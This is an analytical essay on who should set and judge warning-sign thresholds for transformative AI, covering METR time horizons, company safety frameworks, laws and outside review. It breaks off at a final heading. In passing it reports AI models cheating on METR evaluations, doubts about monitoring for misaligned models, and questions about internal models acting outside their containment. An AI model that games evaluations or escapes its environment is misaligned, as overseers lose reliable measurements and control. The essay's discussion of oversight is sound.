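# Who should take part in identifying warning signs of transformative AI

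## What a warning sign is, and the tasks involved in finding one

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be large and hard to reverse. A warning sign is a smaller, earlier development that people take to mean such effects are close. It might be a test score passing a certain level, or the first case of a firm replacing a whole department with software. Governments, companies and researchers look for such signs to have time to prepare. At present, a small group of technical experts and company staff mostly decides which developments count as warning signs and whether one has appeared.

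Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, use "transformative AI" in this sense, with examples ranging from AI that manages safety-critical infrastructure to language models that corrupt online information. Other writers set the bar higher. In 2016 the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky reserved the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found four definitions somewhat ambiguous and argued that the core idea is "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. One of their examples is electricity, because healthcare and trade now depend on it so heavily that trying to abolish it would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. On this account,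 AI can be transformative without resembling a human mind, and the change doesn't have to be bad.

### Why anyone wants the warning early

When a technology's effects may be hard to undo, both waiting to see them and acting in advance are risky. Nobody can foresee the effects well enough before deployment to know what to regulate. By the time the effects are plain, businesses, habits and laws have grown up around the technology, and changing course is difficult or impossible. This is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

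Warning signs are an attempt to find a time when people can usefully act. Cremer and Whittlestone want to direct effort at applications that are close enough to deployment for people to influence them, but whose effects haven't begun. Whether such a time exists depends on how much time passes between the sign and the change. They concede that some milestones could lead to very rapid further progress, and a sign that appears only a week before the change would be of little use.

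### An indicator: the length of software task that AI can complete

An indicator is something observable that people use to track AI progress or its effects. One of the best known is the "time horizon" published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit. It measures an AI model's ability by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

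METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and falls back on experts' estimates. It then runs the AI model six times on each task, scores the attempts automatically, and has people check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human time *t*:

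$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are fitted separately for each model. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve passes through 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the shorter *t* at which it passes through 0.8. The 80% horizon is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without checking it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October 2026, gives the highest 80% horizon as about 3.1 hours (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.7 hours), for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same model's 50% horizon was about 17.4 hours.

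An 80% horizon of three hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model is usually several times faster. A model with that horizon may not be able to do every three-hour piece of office work, because the test tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. The human times are also closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of somebody who already knows the project.

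The growth of the measure has attracted more attention than its level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's fit for the period after 2023 puts the doubling time at about 129 days. The newest measurements come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a work week.

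The same multiple on this scale can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

So far this is only an indicator. It yields a warning sign once someone picks a value and says what reaching it would mean. Suppose an advisory body decides that an 80% horizon of 40 hours (a working week, chosen here for illustration) would mean that AI is about to take over most AI research. That warning sign is a claim about the world, and it may be wrong. A threshold, by contrast, is the level of an indicator, or of estimated risk, at which someone is supposed to act. The same body could believe in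 the 40-hour sign and still set the threshold at 20 hours, because preparations take time.

### Six tasks

Getting from "AI might change everything" to a decision involves at least six tasks:

1. choosing which outcomes to worry about
2. proposing indicators
3. estimating how likely the outcome is, and how soon
4. setting the threshold
5. judging whether AI has crossed it
6. deciding the response

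Some of these are mostly questions of fact, but others also depend on values, so two people who agreed on all the facts could still reasonably disagree about the answer.

Choosing which outcomes to watch for takes both technical knowledge and value judgment. The time horizon matters to METR largely because AI agents might automate AI research and greatly speed it up. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which this happens and many years of progress at the current rate fit into months. Technical knowledge helps in judging whether this could happen, but not much in deciding whether it deserves more attention than, for example, the loss of office jobs or the manipulation of elections. A bookkeeper and a machine learning researcher may well rank these differently without either of them being mistaken.

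Proposing indicators is a more factual task, because it depends on whether the thing measured moves with the outcome. METR's time horizon chart measures software tasks, which suit a test partly because a computer can score them, and there is decent evidence that AI does better on them than on other tasks. For the chart's November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Many people still believe the chart tracks the outcome. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes enthusiasts who share it as evidence that AI may soon replace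 a large proportion of knowledge workers.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compares a projected 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with data on real work inside OpenAI. He finds the projection 133 times too long, which would put the real figure at around 12 minutes. That ratio makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from other scores, not measured by METR. With the 3.1 hours in METR's own file, the gap would be about fifteenfold, which is still large, though even that compares different models. The gap also suggests that people who do the work could tell test designers something about what the tests leave out.

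Estimating likelihood and timing is also a factual task, however uncertain the answer. METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the same doubling times can be applied to both. Going from 3.1 hours to 40 takes about 3.7 doublings. Counting from April 2026, the hypothetical warning sign would arrive in the summer of 2027 if each doubling takes 129 days, or in the summer of 2028 at the older pace of seven months. These dates call for caution, because Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had by early March called predictions of the measure made in January much too conservative. The probability that automated research would follow a 40-hour horizon is harder to estimate than the date, because a curve fitted to software tasks cannot settle it.

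With the threshold, values come back in, and a little arithmetic shows where. Acting on a sign when no larger change follows is a false alarm; failing to act when one does is a miss. Let *p* be the probability that the larger change follows, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting is worthwhile, on average, when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

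One should act at a probability of 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and at 50% if the two are equally bad. Forecasters can supply *p*, but *F* and *M* add up harms to different people, such as patients who get a drug later and workers who lose a living, and somebody has to decide how those harms compare. Cremer and Whittlestone lean towards a low bar because it is better to overspend slightly on monitoring than to overlook something important. That seems right for monitoring, which is cheap, but it doesn't automatically apply to halting a product, where *F* is far larger.

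Even the seemingly technical choice between the 50% and the 80% horizon depends on what one is worried about. A hacker who can try again after every failure may be dangerous with a model that succeeds 50% of the time, while an employer deciding whether to do without staff would probably want a success rate well above 80%. A rule triggered by an eight-hour horizon would have taken effect in February 2026 on the 50% measure, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a horizon of about 12 hours. On the 80% measure, no model in METR's October file comes close to eight hours.

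Judging whether AI has crossed the threshold would be the most factual of the tasks if the measurements were sound, but current measurements can be unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time hardly changed, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 20 hours could mean anything from about 9 to 46. Cheating can distort the results even more. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Metavert, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the evaluators excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not endorse any of these figures.

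In such cases somebody has to use judgement. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded, partly from earlier trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. For the later Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was "uncertain" but thought full automation of AI research "unlikely", in a text that Anthropic had a chance to review and edit. These verdicts may well be sound. But if the tests can't show whether a model has crossed the line, people have to decide by again weighing false alarms against misses.

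Finally, the response could be more frequent testing, tighter security, a public debate, or a delay to a release. Experts can say which measures are likely to work, but who should bear the burden of them is a political question. Decisions about the response can't be left until last, because a false alarm does harm through the response to it, and nobody can set a sensible threshold without knowing what it will trigger.

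### Who might take part, and how

Five kinds of people could do some of this work. AI researchers build the models and the tests, and many of them work for the companies whose products they assess. Experts from other fields, such as economists or cognitive scientists, know the areas in which the effects would appear. Superforecasters are chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, whatever their profession. People who would live with the results, such as workers whose jobs AI might take over, often know from experience how a technology works in practice. Randomly chosen citizens don't need special knowledge or a special stake. The case for including them is that a group drawn by lot can resemble the population that decision-makers act for.

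There are also several ways of asking them:

- In a survey, many people answer fixed questions, usually alone and within minutes.
- An online consultation is open to whoever turns up, and participants can often add proposals of their own or vote on those of others.
- A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after its members have read balanced material and discussed it in small groups, so that organisers can see how opinions move.
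- A citizens' assembly also starts from random selection, but its members hear evidence, argue it through and agree on recommendations.
- Participatory technology assessment is the broader name for organised processes in which non-experts judge a technology and its likely effects, and it may use any of these formats.

Cremer and Whittlestone caution that some consultations exist mainly to make an already chosen technology look legitimate. Any format can be used this way, and participants' influence depends on which task they are given. A citizens' assembly that chooses which outcomes matter influences everything that follows, while one that comments on a finished response plan may have almost no influence.

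We then need to decide which of these people should do which of the six tasks. The pace of AI progress limits the options. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, it would grow from about three hours to about thirteen during a process that takes nine months from the first invitation to the final report. That process is fast enough for deciding what to worry about, which doesn't change from one quarter to the next, but far too slow for judging whether last week's model has crossed a threshold.

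## Who sets and judges the thresholds now

The companies that build the most advanced AI write most of the thresholds themselves. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published safety frameworks. Each framework lists the dangerous abilities the company watches for and the precautions it will take when a model has them. Laws in Europe and California now refer to these documents, and a few outside groups check some of the companies' conclusions.

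### Three company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons. Another concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, in positions where it could do serious sabotage. The fourth, automated research, is the closest to the 40-hour example above. Anthropic will treat it as crossed in either of two cases:

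- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five.
- AI is progressing, or Anthropic expects it to progress, twice as fast as it would without much help from AI, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

"Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one. Because progress multiplies, this is a higher bar than doubling a year's gain. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from extra computing power and better algorithms together, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

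Both cases leave a lot to the judgement of people who work for Anthropic. Staff experts write a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risks other developers already create.

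The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for automated research and novel weapons.

A full outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out information that matters. If the company wrongly concludes that the model is below the threshold, the rule doesn't require a review, even though a second opinion would be most useful in that case. The trust can ask for a review at any time, and Anthropic has invited several voluntarily. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must supply risk analyses and whether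 their arguments are good enough.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a comparable threshold for AI that improves itself. The threshold is reached when a full generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. A threefold speed-up would therefore probably cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Inside OpenAI, one committee advises management on risk decisions and a board committee oversees those decisions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave the company 90% for each committee.

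Google DeepMind also sets its own thresholds, but its framework contains much less about who judges them. Stelling and colleagues gave it 0% both for naming a person responsible for each risk and for having a management committee on risk. They also quote phrases that don't specify who decides, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Companies draw different lines even for the same danger. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected their thresholds for cyberattacks. Amazon's threshold is met if a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge, could use AI to find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. One of the conditions in the framework of Magic, a smaller developer, is a tenfold fall in an expert's cost of finding such flaws. Nvidia, Cohere and Naver had not specified any threshold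 for cyberattacks, and xAI relied on its models to refuse harmful requests.

A company can also drop a threshold. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have had a good reason for the change, but people outside the company had no way to tell.

### What the law adds

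The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI that poses "systemic" risks. Developers can show they comply by signing the Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. The dangers they must consider include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. So a public process has settled part of the first task, choosing which outcomes to worry about.

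The company still decides how much risk is acceptable and makes the first judgement about whether a model exceeds that level. It has to leave a safety margin, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The margin should allow for the chance that a model improves after the assessment, that testers fail to draw out everything it can do, or that users get round the safeguards. The company must also give its reasons for releasing a model. It may revise its framework if it informs the AI Office, which can question whether the revised framework satisfies the Code.

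California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. The legislature defined catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Each company sets its own thresholds for identifying models that could contribute to such an incident. It may change them, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

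The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. The fines do not address frameworks whose commitments are too weak. They may also encourage companies to keep their thresholds vague, because a precise threshold is easier to violate.

Illinois has gone further on checking compliance. Starting in 2028, a law signed in July 2026 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These audits can establish whether a company followed its rules, but none of the three laws requires anyone outside the company to judge whether the threshold is in the right place.

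### How far companies consult anyone about tolerable risk

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the matter, and 100% means exemplary treatment. The best overall score was 34% and the median was 18%.

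One criterion is whether the company consults the public or regulators about how much risk to tolerate. A company gets full marks only if it has a structured process for public input and states when regulators must have a say. The table also shows results for a related criterion, whether the company describes in words the most risk it would accept.

| Company | Overall score | Describes the risk it would accept | Consults the public or regulators about it |
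|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% |

Even Google DeepMind's 10% for consultation is generous, since the company received it for mentioning "relevant high-quality research" and information from industry forums, neither of which involves consulting the public or a regulator. The criterion also has little effect on the ranking, because it makes up only about 0.9% of the overall score by the study's weights. A company could come close to full marks without consulting anyone.

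These scores measure companies' written frameworks, which can differ from what the companies do. A firm might consult regulators regularly without mentioning it in its framework, or promise a consultation and not hold one. xAI, for example, committed to sharing test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. The researchers also checked only whether a process was written down, not whether it was good, so a company can score well for a threshold that is far too high. Some of the scoring is subjective, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Still, the scorers' opinions are unlikely to explain a row of zeros.

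Anthropic has replaced the version the study scored. The current procedure for risk reports includes feedback from staff and usually from "trusted external parties with relevant expertise", but it still has no step for the public to take part.

In other dangerous industries, regulators rather than companies set the thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration limits the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

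AI companies mostly don't say how likely a harm would have to be before they found it unacceptable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no such probability. Setting one is partly a value judgement, and in Britain the public had some part in making that judgement for nuclear power. The inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended in 1987 that the safety authority publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The authority did so the next year, invited comments, and revised the text in 1992.

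A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, copied from the nuclear industry, would be very hard to check for AI. Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on loss of control over AI. The figure could also give a false impression of precision, and I would not expect it to work as a test that a model passes or fails. A stated limit would still be useful, because it would show how much risk a company or regulator was prepared to accept for everybody else, and people could argue about it.

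### The outside judges

Outsiders judge some of the companies' conclusions, mostly by invitation. The most active is METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizon measure. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic argued in February that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

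In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the company's report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable of such damage, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

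Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable an impression and had no way to correct it. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and its comments did not change METR's conclusions, but readers had to take METR's word for that too.

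METR had far more access for its next assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. So even specialists with access to confidential data could not settle whether AI had crossed a threshold.

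On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company's systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge within hours. Anthropic started in October with six people from METR, who got company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as its own risk team. According to the Japanese news report *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access* (Akinai, 2026), the company cannot veto their risk analysis but can redact confidential information.

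This is better than reading a report the company wrote. But the companies still choose which evaluators to let in, and they define the thresholds they are judged against. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang say they think this cannot reassure a rival. Companies can also refuse testing. Days before the pledge, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

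The United Nations has a body with a much wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General recommends 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. The membership must be balanced by region and gender, with no more than two people from the same country or institution. The panel's job is to bring together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military field in a yearly report. The report is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

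The panel includes experts from countries without a leading AI company, but not ordinary citizens. It has no power to inspect a model, set a threshold or order a response. Since it works from existing research, it depends on what the companies choose to publish.

### Signs that only insiders can see

Anthropic's most capable model on 15 July, the date its August report covers, was not available to the public. Anthropic calls it Model 2 and has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

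If a warning sign first appears in such a model, people outside may not know about it, and they can't confirm or dispute it. Even elected politicians have trouble finding out. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in August how often its internally deployed models had acted outside the computing environments meant to contain them. Casar (2026) complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not answered that question or released the logs.

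Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this information. A detailed account of how a model helps to make a pathogen would help someone trying to make one. Anthropic's policy for the most worrying routes to new weapons is to share recommendations with policymakers. Test results can also reveal weaknesses in safeguards before the company has fixed them, and some material is subject to export controls or privacy law.

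Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration of AI research, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason if AI progress is already dangerously fast. But a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same reason, and outsiders who can't see the material can't tell which motive mattered more.

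The most common remedy is to let selected outsiders, such as the six METR evaluators, see the evidence if they keep it confidential. So far this has only added more specialists in testing AI. Companies could give the same access to economists, biosecurity experts or even a few randomly chosen citizens, but the citizens could not discuss what they saw with the public they were meant to represent.

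Summaries reach more people, but readers have to trust whoever wrote them, so they are a poor basis for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. When METR published its assessment, it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it was free to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Some redactions were still hard to describe without revealing the secret.

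A summary may be enough for other tasks. People deciding how to weigh a false alarm against a missed warning sign need to understand how each could affect them. They don't need to know how a company trains its models, and they can work from hypothetical examples. The exception is an unforeseen danger that first appears inside a company. Outsiders can't add it to the list of dangers until they hear of it, and all twelve companies in the December 2025 study scored 10% or less on having a process to look for new kinds of risk before release.

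Delayed publication would help with that, but it would make the evidence less timely. Anthropic already promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed. A longer delay for the full evidence would protect more secrets, but at a doubling time of 129 days, AI's time horizon grows about 2.7-fold in six months. Evidence that old would come too late for a decision about the newest model, though it could still show whether past verdicts were right, including whether the models of July 2026 had crossed their early warning threshold.

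## Arguments from theory for and against a wider circle

Outside reviewers now have some influence over how companies apply their AI thresholds, but nearly all of them specialize in testing AI. There are two main arguments for including other people. The argument from fairness is that people ought to have a say in decisions that may harm them. The argument from accuracy is that a larger or more varied group makes fewer mistakes. Someone could accept the argument from fairness and still doubt that the public would improve a forecast.

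### The people who bear the risk

If a company releases a model that puts a million bookkeepers out of work, the bookkeepers bear a risk that the company chose. Cremer and Whittlestone consider it essential that people affected by AI have a say in how it is governed. Only a few actors, such as governments, defence agencies and firms the size of Google, can afford ambitious AI research, and they face little democratic control. Large firms can lobby against rules, and defence agencies can classify their work.

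In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a similar argument about the study of human extinction and global catastrophe. They want deliberative assemblies to consider proposals for reducing such risks, and a wider pool of ordinary citizens to approve the proposals, because those citizens will bear the risk.

The argument from fairness doesn't require citizens to know much about AI. A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it. But a patient decides only for herself, while a threshold for AI applies to everybody and nobody can opt out. People therefore need a procedure for choosing a common threshold.

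It is hard to say who should take part in that procedure, because transformative AI would affect almost everyone, including people in countries without an AI industry and people not yet born. One reader of Cremer's forum post about the paper, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, objected that it never mentions the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. The objection is fair, but company staff don't represent future generations either, so it mainly counts against treating one national assembly's vote as the consent of everyone affected.

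Being affected also gives people a stronger claim to some tasks than to others. Residents should have a say in where a bridge goes, but not in calculating how much weight it can carry. By the same reasoning, people at risk from AI should help choose which outcomes to worry about and what to do about them. It is less obvious that they should help judge whether a model has passed a test. That depends on whether the judgement is purely factual, and some philosophers of science have argued that such judgements rarely are.

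### How much evidence is enough

The classic version of their argument comes from Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but we could be much less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how certain the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this.

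The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave the name "inductive risk" to the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. For a warning sign, the hypothesis is that a much larger change is close. Under the rule from the first section, acting is worthwhile when the probability *p* of that hypothesis is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss.

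Here *M* is the loss from failing to act, minus the loss the response would have caused. Only the ratio of *M* to *F* affects the threshold, so people only have to estimate how many times worse a miss would be than a false alarm, without putting a price on a lost career or a delayed medicine.

Suppose forecasters put the chance that AI will soon eliminate half of a city's clerical jobs at 20%, and the city could respond with an expensive retraining scheme. The clerks think a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so their threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and they want the scheme now. The taxpayers who would fund it think the two mistakes are equally bad, so their threshold is 50% and they want to wait. Both groups accept the forecast and have done the arithmetic correctly. Better forecasting would settle their disagreement only if it moved the estimate below 10% or above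 50%.

The threshold set by the rule also depends on how well the response works. For the clerks, a miss means a net loss of 9, because retraining would prevent harm worth 10 and costs 1. If retraining prevented only half of that harm, the net loss would be 4, and their threshold would rise from 10% to 20%. Experts on retraining can therefore contribute even to a decision that looks like a pure value judgement. The rule also leaves out the option to decide later. When people can easily look again next month, waiting is more attractive than the rule implies.

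Rudner was mainly concerned with the final step, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists run the same kind of risk much earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A strict statistical test will miss some real effects, which leads to weak regulation and harms public health. A lax test will find effects that don't exist, and industry will pay for unnecessary rules. Using more rats reduces both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

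*How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* (Henschen 2021) illustrates how much can depend on the choice of significance level. If 25 of 100 rats exposed to dioxin have tumours, compared with 15 of 100 unexposed rats, the difference is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, so two laboratories using different levels would disagree about whether the same data are evidence of harm.

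Even counting tumours can involve choosing which error to risk. Douglas describes three evaluations of the same rat liver slides, from a 1978 Dow Chemical study, that each found a different number of tumours. The paper industry commissioned the last evaluation in 1990. Its seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they took a majority vote. An article about the process called agreement among four of the seven a "consensus". The pathologists could also recognise the rats that had received high doses, because those rats' livers showed other damage. They could foresee, then, that calling the borderline growths harmless would make dioxins look safer.

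AI evaluators have their own borderline cases, such as the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests. Whoever decides how to count cheating may also decide whether the model crosses a threshold.

### Whether experts can supply the facts and citizens the values

A natural way to divide the work is for experts to estimate *p* and citizens to choose *F* and *M*. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended the experts' half in 1956, when he argued that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Rudner had already argued that announcing a probability of 20% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 20%, which could also be wrong.

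Jeffrey denied that assigning a probability amounts to accepting another hypothesis. Douglas thinks this answer leads to an endless series of estimates, each about the reliability of the one before it. Henschen replies that the series soon stops in practice. The estimate of the cancer risk depends on how likely the pathologists are to have misread the slides, and researchers can assign a rough probability to that and stop there. This seems right, but someone still has to decide how rough the estimate can be.

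Henschen reports an example from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz of how experts can leave the value judgement to others. Suppose seismologists are 95% sure that there won't be a major earthquake in the next few days. They should tell residents that it makes sense to leave if staying at home during an earthquake would be at least 20 times as harmful as leaving for nothing, rather than sound the all-clear. (The rule above gives 19, because it subtracts the harm of leaving from the harm of a miss.) An Italian court sentenced members of an expert panel to six years in prison over reassurances they gave before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, although most of the convictions were later overturned. Schurz thinks experts get into this kind of trouble when they announce a conclusion instead of a probability and the trade-off it implies.

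For ambiguous data, Henschen suggests calculating the result twice, once with every borderline slide counted as cancerous and once with none. METR did something similar when it published separate horizons for different ways of counting cheating. This shows outsiders how much a judgement matters, but a citizen who learns that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is between 11 and 270 hours still has to decide how cheating should be counted. An evaluation also involves many smaller choices, such as which tasks to include and when to stop looking for hidden abilities. Douglas worries that the people who make public decisions never hear about the risks in such choices. Schurz and Henschen answer that these risks add up to the total uncertainty of the result, which is true as long as the experts notice and report them.

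A further problem for expert advisers is that they often can't choose the form of their reports. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who communicate with policymakers. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, use phrases such as "very low" and "low". An evaluator who is unsure which to use has to consider which mistake would be worse. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue more generally in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. They were replying to Brian MacGillivray, who defends the ideal of keeping values out of risk assessment.

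Isaac Levi raised a different objection in 1962. He argued that only decisions about how to act depend on values, and that scientists need only decide what to believe. His argument may work for particle physics, but it doesn't help much with AI thresholds, because a finding that a model has crossed one is supposed to trigger an action.

I think the division of labour is still a sensible default, with one change. Before an evaluation starts, citizens could tell the evaluators which way to lean when the evidence is ambiguous. A panel of citizens doesn't need to read test logs to say that it would rather have three false alarms than one miss. The evaluators would still make the hundreds of small judgements themselves, but they would not have to rely on their own values or their employer's.

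### Whether a larger group is more accurate

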